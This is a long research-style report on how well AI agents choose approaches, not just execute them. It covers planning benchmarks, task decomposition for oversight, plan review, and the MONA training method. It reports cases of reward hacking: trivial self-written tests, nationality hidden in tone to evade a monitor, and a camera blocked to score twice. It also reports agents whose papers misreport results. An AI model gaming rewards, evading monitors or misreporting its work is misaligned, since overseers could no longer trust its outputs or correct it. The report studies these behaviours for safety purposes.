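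An agent's score on each task is its speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made the task run five times as fast and the agent made it run 1.2 times as fast, the agent scores 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. The best of the 15 models tested, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 0.225 overall, and GPT-5 scored 0.157.

These scores make the gap look larger than it typically is, because the benchmark uses the harmonic mean, which weights low scores heavily. An agent that matched the expert on one task and scored 0.1 on another would have a harmonic mean of 0.18 but an ordinary average of 0.55. The benchmark also counts a change that breaks the tests as no speedup, so a low score can reflect faulty execution as well as a poor approach.

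Most of the AI's changes that passed the tests still left the program slower than the expert's change did. Ma and colleagues also observed what they call convenience bias, the AI's tendency to make small changes that speed up a particular input, whereas experts restructured the code. Each small change would pass a step-by-step review, because it works and makes the program faster.

*GSO* (2025), a similar benchmark, found the same pattern in older models. Many of their changes passed the tests and brought some improvement, but few matched the speed of the expert's version.

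### Valid plans that cost more than they need to

Planning problems make it easier to separate soundness from quality, because a program can check both exactly. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) defines a sound plan as one that can be executed, a valid plan as one that also reaches the goal, and an optimal plan as one that does so at the lowest cost. If two plans are valid, every action in both is permissible and both reach the goal, so any difference in cost is due to the choice of plan.

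*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) measured that difference for Google's Gemini 3 Pro using Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a planner rearranges towers of blocks one block at a time. The researchers measured each plan by its number of actions and could calculate the minimum from a formula.

In most versions of the puzzle, the valid plans were as short as possible or nearly so, even for very large problems. A well-known conventional planner often failed on the same problems or produced longer plans. At least on some tasks, then, capable models can choose efficient routes without anyone comparing alternatives for them.

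The model did worse when each tower contained two of the blocks it needed, so it could not treat the towers separately. It still found a valid plan about 58% of the time, as in the comparable simpler version, but its valid plans were now about 25% to 35% longer than the shortest possible. The share of problems it solved optimally fell from 21% to 10%. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model had learned an efficient strategy for independent towers and fell back on a less efficient one when that strategy didn't apply.

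A valid plan can waste actions. Suppose the planner lifts a block off a tower and puts it on the table, then later picks it up and places it on the goal tower, using four actions. If the goal tower was ready for the block, moving it there directly would have taken two. A step checker would approve all four actions because each one follows the rules.

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring how much worse a sound approach is than the best one, because it compares only valid plans and the best possible result is known. But it covers one model and an artificial puzzle.

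Agents that use software tools face similar choices. *CostBench* (2025) tested whether models could find the cheapest sequence of tool calls, and most did poorly. The plans of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 were about as far from the optimal sequence as those of a greedy policy, which takes whatever looks cheapest at each step. Newer models may well do better.

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compared plans written by language models with plans found by a search program. With the small open model gpt-oss-20b, 23% of planning turns produced an invalid plan even after an attempt at repair, compared with 4% for GPT-5 mini. On tasks where the models never produced an invalid plan, the search program still led by 9.8 percentage points, though these tasks were not a random sample and the figure may not hold for others. In one group of tasks, where actions depend on the state left by earlier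 actions, much of the gap came from valid plans that took extra steps or took them in the wrong order.

### Failures in open-ended research

A research project involves many more choices than a puzzle, and testing an approach may take days. It is also harder to tell whether a disappointing result comes from a poor approach or poor execution.

According to the forum post *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, an AI system wrote a program for graphics chips that ran over 15% faster than the best human versions. Experts said its strategy was similar to that of the best humans "but executed better". The post contrasts this with Muon, a new training method devised by people, which cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%. Executing a familiar approach better can thus bring gains comparable to those from a new one, although the two tasks were different.

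*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes models trying to shorten the training of an image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by adjusting the length of an existing training schedule. Anthropic's later model Fable introduced new ideas, so some models are more likely than others to stay with a familiar approach.

On larger projects, a careful check of the work could still catch many failures. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 135 papers that nine AI agents wrote on open scientific problems. Of these, 90 didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that some work had been completed. The targets set by a scientist were missed in 83 papers, which could result from bad strategy, bad execution or both. A paper can have several of these faults, so the counts don't show which one was decisive.

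### Rediscovering a training method

Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI describe a more direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked two AI models to invent a new way of training language models and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen SDPO.

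GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's method produced none. Sol's figure would be 35% without an adjustment for the extra training time its method needed. Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Owen and Bye excluded these scores from the results.

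Newer models also fell short of the original result, even though they had probably learned about SDPO in training. This suggests that the lack of a good enough idea doesn't fully explain the earlier models' results. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly reconstructing the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative results. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

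Fable 5.1's attempt is hard to classify as a failure of approach or of execution. The model began with an approach known to work, but its own experiments led it to choose a worse one. The final method on its own looks like a poor choice of approach, but weak execution probably led to that choice.

### Good ideas dropped too early

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar pattern. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished research papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to graphics chips. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

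The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. But the original authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong afterwards, by testing these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropping them when the tests failed. One agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. The other had planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

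Both agents later reran experiments and corrected details, but neither started again with a different approach. They finished with more than half of their budgets for model use unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain why.

It is hard to say how much of this a step checker would have prevented. It could have objected when one of the papers concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of that kind could work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". But a small experiment can be correctly run and honestly reported yet still be too weak to justify abandoning an idea. The checker would have to judge both whether the experiment was sound and whether the evidence was strong enough for the decision that followed.

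A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced most of the failures. That agent spent nearly all its money in just over two days, mostly trying different hypotheses, and had little left to develop the one it chose. The study still covers only two research questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the agents'. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become fixed on their early conclusions.

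Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including the use of hand-picked examples, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more accurate but did not improve the approach.

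## Who checks the way a task is divided

The AI systems that reviewed the agents' research papers could read a whole draft, but some tasks are too large to check as a whole. A person might need weeks to check a long report on climate policy, and might lack the expertise for much of it. One proposal is to divide such a task into pieces small enough for people to check, then combine the answers.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, illustrate the method with a report on measures against climate change:

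1. Someone divides the task into simpler questions, such as which measures are most promising.
2. If a question is still too hard, they divide it again. The question about promising measures might lead to one about how much it would help to reduce food waste.
3. Once a question is simple enough, a person or a model answers it, and a supervisor checks the answer.
4. A person or a model uses these answers to respond to the question above them, and a supervisor checks that response too. This continues up to the original task.

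The idea has several sources. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. Ought called its version factored cognition, which breaks a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, which trains models to help people evaluate work on harder tasks. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) explains that each level therefore relies on feedback from the level below.

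### A division with nothing wrong in it

Suppose a city asks an AI system what to do about floods in a riverside district. The system proposes a flood wall and divides the question into four parts: the cost of the land ($10 million), construction ($50 million), upkeep ($20 million) and the damage the wall would prevent ($100 million). Four people check the four answers and find them correct. The system calculates a net benefit of $20 million and recommends the wall.

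It could instead have divided the question by policy:

| Policy | Cost | Damage prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood wall | $80 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| Restoring wetlands upstream | $30 million | $75 million | $45 million |
| Buying the most exposed homes | $50 million | $60 million | $10 million |

The wall has a regret of $25 million, but the person checking the construction estimate is looking at the price of concrete and has no reason to think about wetlands. The person checking the final recommendation sees four correct answers and a correct sum. Only someone reviewing how the task was divided is well placed to notice what is missing.

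Even someone who checks how the task is divided might not notice the problem. Reviewers usually check whether a list of costs covers everything without counting anything twice, and this list does. A careful reviewer could object that the four parts answer a narrower question than the city asked. But if the city had asked whether a flood wall was worth building, that objection wouldn't apply, and the wetlands would still be the better policy. Dividing the task by policy also takes more work, because each policy needs its own four estimates, for a total of 12 instead of four.

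### Summarising books in fixed pieces

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method on whole books, mostly novels. A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gave about 200 passages for an average book. A model summarised each passage, then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued in this way until one summary covered the whole book.

People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries so it could learn from their preferences. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for it. Results at one level did not affect the model's rewards or penalties at any other.

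This saved a lot of work. A labeller took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as handling one piece. But it also meant that no labeller had the job of judging how the task was divided.

The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, though on average they were much worse than the human ones. Raters also scored summaries of whole books lower than summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

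Some of the faults in the summaries probably came from the way the task was divided. The summaries often read like a list of events, even though labellers were instructed to value larger themes over lists. A growing resentment between two characters may appear only in small details spread over many chapters, each too minor to include in a chapter's summary, so the details are gone by the time the model summarises the whole book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The model reported a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance.

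The researchers also found that randomly moving the boundaries between passages changed the final summaries significantly. They didn't test another way of dividing the book, such as by following each main character, so it's unclear how much a better division would have helped. They thought a learned division might fix some of the problems, but perhaps not the loss of themes. Their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they don't need this division, but the same difficulty can arise on tasks that are still too large for one model or reviewer.

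### Revising a division against known answers

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought (2023) tested a way to improve how a task is divided. They wrote programs that used a language model to answer questions about scientific papers. They started with a simple division, ran it on papers for which they knew the right answers, and looked through a record of every step to find where it went wrong. Then they revised the failed step and tried again.

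One task was to find out whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The first program picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from that. It answered correctly for 71% of the 48 trials. In all 14 errors, the trial had used a placebo, but the program had failed to pick the part of the paper where this was clearest.

The researchers then combined two ways of dividing the task, both based on how they read such papers. The first was to identify the trial's groups, then check whether any had received a placebo and whether participants could tell which group they were in. The second was to apply the original question to each paragraph and combine the answers. Together they reached 98%, but the records showed that nearly all the improvement came from the second. Whenever the first method found a possible placebo group, it also found that participants might have known which group they were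 in, so its answer was "unclear". A supervisor choosing between the two in advance could easily have preferred the one that failed.

| Task | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Better divisions produced only part of these gains. In the third task, about half of the improvement came from showing the model examples of good answers. In the first task, a simple rule that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94% without a language model, but it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

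Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answer, so they were using outcome feedback to choose how to supervise the process. The iron review has no known correct answer. But the method in the last row of the table, which they developed on medical trials, was also the best of those they tried in a different field. A developer might therefore choose a way to divide the task using questions with known answers, then use it on similar questions whose answers are unknown.

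### Divisions that help people repair programs

How a task is divided can also make checking easier. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write programs for competition problems and then reorganise each program into smaller functions with described purposes. They wanted the reorganisation that would most help a person repair a faulty program.

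They measured this by *assistive value*, the area under a graph of the share of tests the program passes against repair time. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at first and a programmer has an hour to repair it. If one way of dividing the task lets the programmer get every test passing after 10 minutes, its assistive value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. A division that delays this until 40 minutes has a value of 0.4 × 40 + 1 × 20 = 36.

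The researchers recorded people repairing programs using different divisions of the task, and gave GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse divisions as examples. GPT-4 then criticised, revised and ranked new divisions. The researchers tested these in a study with 30 programmers and 30 problems, which took 177 hours in total. The divisions raised the share of programs that non-experts fully repaired from 30.0% to 63.3%, and the share for experts from 56.7% to 90.0%. Non-experts also worked 3.3 times as fast, and experts 2.4 times as fast.

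The programmers were poor judges of which division would help them. When they compared two divisions without attempting the repair, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time. GPT-4 with the examples picked it 78.1% of the time.

These results show how much a division can matter to a supervisor, but Wen and colleagues kept the underlying solution the same by rejecting any division that changed the program's outputs on the tests. A better division therefore made it easier to find faults in one approach, but they didn't ask the programmers whether a different approach would be better.

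Sometimes the approach itself was wrong. In one problem about opening and closing doors, the new division put the code for a single door in its own function. This made it obvious that the program treated each door separately, although the problem linked them. A clear division can reveal a wrong approach, but it wouldn't reveal that a workable approach, such as a flood wall, is worse than an alternative, such as wetlands.

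### Agents that divide work among other agents

AI agents now routinely divide tasks. An *orchestrator* is a model that splits a task into parts and gives them to other agents. The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) creates these agents as it needs them and can learn from past tasks how to divide the work. Its objective is to complete the task, with an optional deduction for cost. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes an orchestrator that plans from milestone to milestone instead of settling every subtask at the start, so it can revise the plan as it learns more. This orchestrator scored 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the strongest alternatives on seven benchmarks.

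This training favours whatever has led to success, like the outcome training discussed earlier, so it does compare ways of dividing a task. But a single reward for the final result covers several decisions at once. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, point out that the same division may succeed when several agents work on a hard subtask and fail when only one does. Suppose a good division succeeds 80% of the time with several agents and 30% with one, while a poor division succeeds 50% of the time with several. If training happens to pair the good division with one agent and the poor division with several, the poor division will earn more reward.

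Wu and Lu's system therefore chooses the division first, then keeps it fixed while trying different ways of carrying out the subtasks, so any difference in the results isn't due to the division. The system outperformed earlier orchestrators on tasks including mathematics, coding and planning, and it made fewer calls to other agents than the trained ones did. Like the trained orchestrators, it needs a score for the final result, which the city won't have when it chooses between a wall and wetlands.

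### Approving a plan before it runs

Where there is no score, a person can review the agent's plan. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for agents that work with people, the user can edit the plan and must accept it before the agent acts. Its developers hoped users would contribute their own knowledge and planning skill, and then need to watch the agent less closely.

An experiment with 248 people found less benefit than this suggests. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave participants six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, with plans written by the older model GPT-3.5-turbo. Only some participants could edit the plans. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 on whether it covered the task's requirements in the right form and detail. Three of the six original plans were flawless.

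Editing lowered the average rating from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7, mainly because people damaged good plans. It improved only one of the flawed plans. Between 79% and 97% of participants who couldn't edit trusted each flawed plan to give a correct result. Some of the flaws would have been hard for a newcomer to spot. In one plan, a single step contained two currency trades, but the agent could carry out only one action per step.

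He et al. measured whether people could tell a correct plan from a faulty one. It is probably harder to recognise that a correct plan is worse than one nobody has written. In another experiment, *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) found that people don't always prefer the plans that help them most.

Professionals also rely on plans. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, who regularly used coding agents. Planning with the agent was one of four ways they supervised it. Some treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do, and checked the plan instead of the code. This saves time, but makes it more important to review the plan well.

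The plans themselves may not prompt a comparison. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 85 plans that developers had saved in public software projects. They most often contained implementation steps, the files to change, and tests. A reviewer can check all of these without learning what other approaches the agent considered. (Most of the plans came from a single project, so they may not be typical.)

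*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested the effect of showing people the alternatives, in a study of 48 people using an agent for data analysis. Participants rarely thought of other approaches on their own. When the researchers showed them paths the agent could have taken but didn't, they relied less on results that didn't suit their needs. They saw these paths only after the agent had finished, but a developer could also include alternatives in a plan. If the city's system had listed wetlands as an option it had set aside, an official could have asked why.

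### Making the division a step

Supporters of factored cognition reply that a supervisor can check the division like any other piece of work. As Ought wrote, "task decomposition is another subtask, after all." If the division is too hard to check directly, someone can divide that job too, by asking what the possible divisions are, what each would probably lead to, and which is best.

The reply is right that the method allows comparison. The climate example from Wu and colleagues begins with a request for a list of the most promising measures, so it compares policies from the start. A system that always made this request would probably have considered the wetlands.

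But even when the division is itself a step, the supervisor still has to decide what to check it for. The list of the wall's costs would still pass if the supervisor checked only whether the division is sound. Checking whether it is the best division requires someone to propose others, and a list of possible divisions can omit the best one even if every division on it is good. The supervisor then has to decide whether to check only that the list is sound or also that nothing better is missing from it.

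Someone also has to predict which division would give the best result. The surest way is to carry out each of them, but the amount of work grows quickly. Suppose the system splits each question into five at each of three levels, giving 5³ = 125 small questions. Trying three divisions of the original question, and only one of each question below it, gives 375. Trying three divisions at every level gives (3 × 5)³ = 3,375.

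Moving the problem up a level still helps, because there are fewer choices to review. This example has 125 small questions but only one division at the top, and a mistake there affects everything below it. A supervisor with limited time could compare several ways of dividing the original question, then accept the first sound division of each question below it. This wouldn't help if the important choice were further down, such as whether to sort the participants in one part of a medical review.

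The series of reviews has to stop somewhere. It can stop when someone compares actual results, as Reppert and colleagues did using known answers, or when someone accepts a judgement about which division looks best.

### Specifying the outcome instead

Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Ought's post, questioned whether people should spend their effort on these reviews. He doubted that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow more complex. If he knew what outcome a machine learning system had been trained for, and in what environment, he thought he could probably predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. He thought it would probably also be easier to automatically generate inputs that make the trained system fail, and so to guard against them. He concluded that limited human supervision might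 be better spent on specifying the desired outcome than on improving complicated processes.

Reviewing a plan seems to be a weak check when people have nothing to compare it with. Ought's researchers needed known answers to find out which of their two sensible ways of dividing a task worked, and orchestrators learn from final results how to divide tasks.

Vendrov's argument is less convincing where a system can do well on the specified measure without doing what people want, as with the assistant that nudges its users. A supervisor can't tell from the measure alone which shortcut the system will find. Many small steps may be tedious to read, but a reviewer can at least find the one that went wrong.

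For the flood question, the officials would do well to spend some of their time on the outcome. If they asked for whichever policy had the largest benefit after costs, a report that covered only a wall would plainly be incomplete. They would still have to choose before anyone could observe the benefits, because the floods that would show which policy was best might not come for decades.

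## Judging an approach before it is tried

The officials choosing between a flood wall and wetlands can't wait for the floods, but they can estimate how useful each plan is likely to be. Ought's process-based business adviser learned from estimates like these, which this report calls foresight approval. Foresight approval lets a supervisor rate one sound plan above another, which checking only for soundness does not. It can therefore teach a system to prefer better approaches without rewarding it for results, if the supervisor's predictions are good enough.

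### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built a training method on this idea, called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward by carrying out an undesired plan over several steps. For example, an agent might block a sensor early in a task so that it can collect unearned rewards later.

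Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that come after it. In situation s, it favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with a supervisor's prediction, and favours the action with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval reward, the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic because training adjusts each action only according to its own reward, so all the foresight has to come from the supervisor.

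The approval reward resembles the progress measure described earlier in this report, but a supervisor predicts it instead of measuring it. MONA rules out labels computed from sampled completions, such as Math-Shepherd's, because approval must not depend on what happens after the action.

A supervisor using MONA can compare approaches only if the steps are large enough. If the agent's first action is to submit a plan, the supervisor can give the wetlands plan more approval than the wall. But if each action is a single click or a line of arithmetic, nobody judges the plan as a whole. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that supervisors can evaluate accurately.

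### Three test environments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments where cheating takes more than one step. Within each environment, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions.

In the first environment, a language model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the program's score depended on how many of them it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as several with the same answer, and then a program that always gave that answer. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but did much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

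The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score. Suppose trivial tests score 0.8 and thorough tests score 0.9, and the model's programs pass all of the trivial tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests, because they earn a total of 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08, while thorough tests earn 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79. MONA trains the test-writing step on the test score alone, so it favours thorough tests, which earn 0.09 rather than 0.08.

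This works only if thorough tests get a slightly higher score. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said that the scoring model probably did score more comprehensive tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had scored thorough and less thorough tests equally, MONA would not have trained the other model to favor thorough ones.

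In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described one teacher's finances favourably when the application said she was Welsh, and more doubtfully when the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality.

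The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, where a camera detects it and ends the task. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, then pushing both boxes into the hole to score twice. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this, but agents trained using MONA with accurate approval did not.

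### How accurate the foresight has to be

Camera Dropbox also let the researchers vary the quality of the approval. They calculated how valuable each action would be to an agent that behaved as intended, used these values as perfect approval, and then added random noise. The agent did what they wanted more consistently as the quality of the approval increased.

When the approval was very noisy, the agent needed to consider rewards from more than one step to perform well. Looking further ahead also made it more likely to discover the trick with the camera. But even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon long enough for the agent to do the task and short enough that it didn't cheat.

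Choosing between two workable approaches probably requires more accurate foresight than rejecting a disastrous one, because the difference in value can be small. Suppose a supervisor scores plans out of 100, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. The supervisor will almost never prefer a plan worth 0 to one worth 60, but will prefer a plan worth 60 to one worth 65 about 36% of the time. Choosing the plan worth 60 loses only 5 points, so a supervisor with rough foresight can avoid disasters but still make many smaller mistakes.

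### Approval that depends on results

Trying an action and seeing what happens is the obvious way to improve a prediction, but it can let cheating return. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this on the loan applications. They gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and based the approval on how good the resulting decision was, instead of asking a model whether the application looked good. The agent was still optimising only one step, but it again learned to cheat by conveying nationality through its tone, because the fixed model responded to it.

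Having to judge an approach before it is tried makes it harder to find the best one. Ought's researchers found out which of two sensible ways of dividing a task worked by testing both against known answers. But MONA loses some of its protection if approval depends on running the plan. Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce approval, some safer than others.

| Basis for approval | What the agent can learn | Main weakness |
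|---|---|---|
| The supervisor imagines finishing the task after the agent's action | Actions that would help the supervisor do the task | Excludes plans the supervisor couldn't complete |
| The supervisor predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Plans whose benefits the supervisor can see | The prediction may be wrong |
| A prediction market or research team makes the prediction | Plans that better-informed people can follow | They may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from cheating |
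| The supervisor finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | Plans that work in the supervisor's hands | The agent may nudge the supervisor into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Plans that work in the simulator | Most of the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning return |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Anything that earns a high reward | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

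They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and designed the approval in their main experiments to represent it. Under the first option, an official would approve the wetlands plan only if she could carry it out herself. Under the second, she would only need to understand how storing water upstream lowers the flood. The researchers left it to others to measure how much safety and performance each option provides.

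A supervisor can also bring results back into the judgment without running anything, by predicting them. Filan raises this problem, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and a supervisor approves the first paragraph after correctly predicting that the finished book will sell well. If it will sell well because it contains clever propaganda, the supervisor has rewarded the first step of a harmful plan. The problem arises when the supervisor foresees the success but not its cause, since a supervisor who foresaw neither would have had no special reason to approve the paragraph, and one who foresaw the propaganda would have rejected it. Lindner thinks this partial foresight is unlikely when a person works through the plan, but more likely with something like a prediction market. He said his team had no general method for designing approval that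 avoids it.

### How an agent can do better than its supervisor

MONA doesn't limit an agent to what its supervisor would have done. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for the case in which an action's approval score equals the value an expert would achieve by taking over after it. An agent trained perfectly on these scores does at least as well as the expert.

Suppose an expert reviewer always pools the participants in the iron trials and writes a review worth 60 points. Given data already sorted by iron level, she would write one worth 85. The agent would learn to sort the participants, although the expert never does this herself. But if the sorted data confused her and her review was worth only 50, the agent would learn to pool, even if it could have written a review worth 90 from the sorted data. An approach that the expert can't finish well looks bad, just as it did when a weak completer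 estimated the value of steps.

The MONA paper shows that the method finds the best policy if approval instead reflects the value of continuing in the best possible way. So the obstacle to finding the best approach is that nobody can supply perfect approval, rather than the myopic training itself.

An agent trained with MONA won't learn strategies that its supervisors can't understand, whether harmful or very good. Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss of the good ones. In 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the potential harm from those systems was limited. They intended it for systems that are far more capable than people and whose mistakes or cheating nobody could reliably detect.

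### Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues use a move in the board game Go as an example of what MONA might lose. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo had trained on whether it won, so it could learn a move even if nobody saw the point of it. The researchers think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

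The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strategy that wins must be good, even if it is baffling. But a baffling business plan that gets a high score may be a discovery or may exploit a fault in the scoring, and a supervisor may be unable to tell which.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks Move 37 is a weaker example than it seems. Lee Sedol was away from the table when AlphaGo played it, and when he returned he thought hard about it rather than dismissing it. Commentators who found the move unusual still seemed to grasp much of the idea. Filan suspects that a strong amateur wouldn't have rated it highly but a top professional might have. Some of the new opening moves that Go programs discovered were harder to appreciate, but players could often see their point by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200.

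Still, a supervisor who recognises that a move isn't a blunder has judged only that it is sound. To teach an agent to play Move 37, the supervisor would have to rate it above the other reasonable moves, and Filan said the commentators didn't understand why it was the best one. Lindner suggested that a team of experts with time to debate the move might have worked out why.

Filan proposed an experiment to settle how much performance MONA would lose. Researchers would train a Go program on approval from a model that plays like a strong amateur, then measure how far the program surpassed the amateur. Lindner agreed that the program would be unable to find some brilliant moves, but thought it might still become much better than any person, because people are much better at evaluating moves than at inventing them.

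### Whether a supervisor can follow a long project

Sceptics of this kind of training object that in a long project, a good action, even one that takes no stroke of genius, often makes sense only to someone who has done the work so far. Suppose that after weeks on the flood question, an AI system proposes asking an upstream farmer for old well records. Because of something odd in the groundwater data, these records may show whether wetlands would work. A supervisor who hasn't studied the data would see the proposal as just one of hundreds of reasonable questions to ask.

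The supervisor has to judge whether the question matters, as well as whether it is reasonable. An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to advance the project except through the supervisor's approval, so if hundreds of other questions look equally good, training gives the agent no reason to pick the one that matters. To tell them apart, the supervisor might have to repeat much of the agent's work. The problem is worst for actions meant to gather information, since the hunch behind them can be hard to explain. If the sceptics are right, MONA reduces capability so much that an agent trained this way might achieve little of importance.

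Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, have several replies. The agent can explain why an action is a good idea before the supervisor judges it, although they acknowledge that this may also help a bad action win approval. The supervisor can read the record of earlier steps. Because approval is needed only during training, it can come from slow and expensive methods such as a forecasting tournament or a whole research project.

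Lindner's main argument is that judging is easier than inventing. He told Filan that when he advises students, he often sees a research proposal that he recognises as a great idea but would never have thought of. He therefore expects that his approval could train an agent to do research much better than he does, and that approval from better researchers could make the agent better still.

The two sides disagree partly about what the supervisor judges. Lindner's students hand him a complete proposal, written to make sense on its own, while the sceptics are thinking of a single action in the middle of a project. Choosing an overall approach is closer to Lindner's case. The reasons for a plan for the flood question can fit in a few pages, so a supervisor doesn't need weeks of background to assess it.

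### Approval from a trained model

People can't judge every action during training, so a model would probably have to learn to give the approval. Heath (2026) tried this with two simple models in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other whether it would lead to cheating. The approval reward was the first prediction minus the second.

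| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent never cheated but usually failed to do the task, most likely because it had hardly begun to learn. Its best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million for the results in the first two rows, which Heath took from the data released with MONA. An agent that can barely push a box has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating isn't strong evidence of safety. Longer training might make the agent more capable, lead it to cheat, or both. Most settings had only one run, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance.

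### Predicting which research ideas will work

Research ideas test foresight more realistically, because reviewers can judge an idea in advance and then see the result. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas in language processing, some written by experts and some by a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on one idea, and other experts reviewed the finished work without knowing the idea's source.

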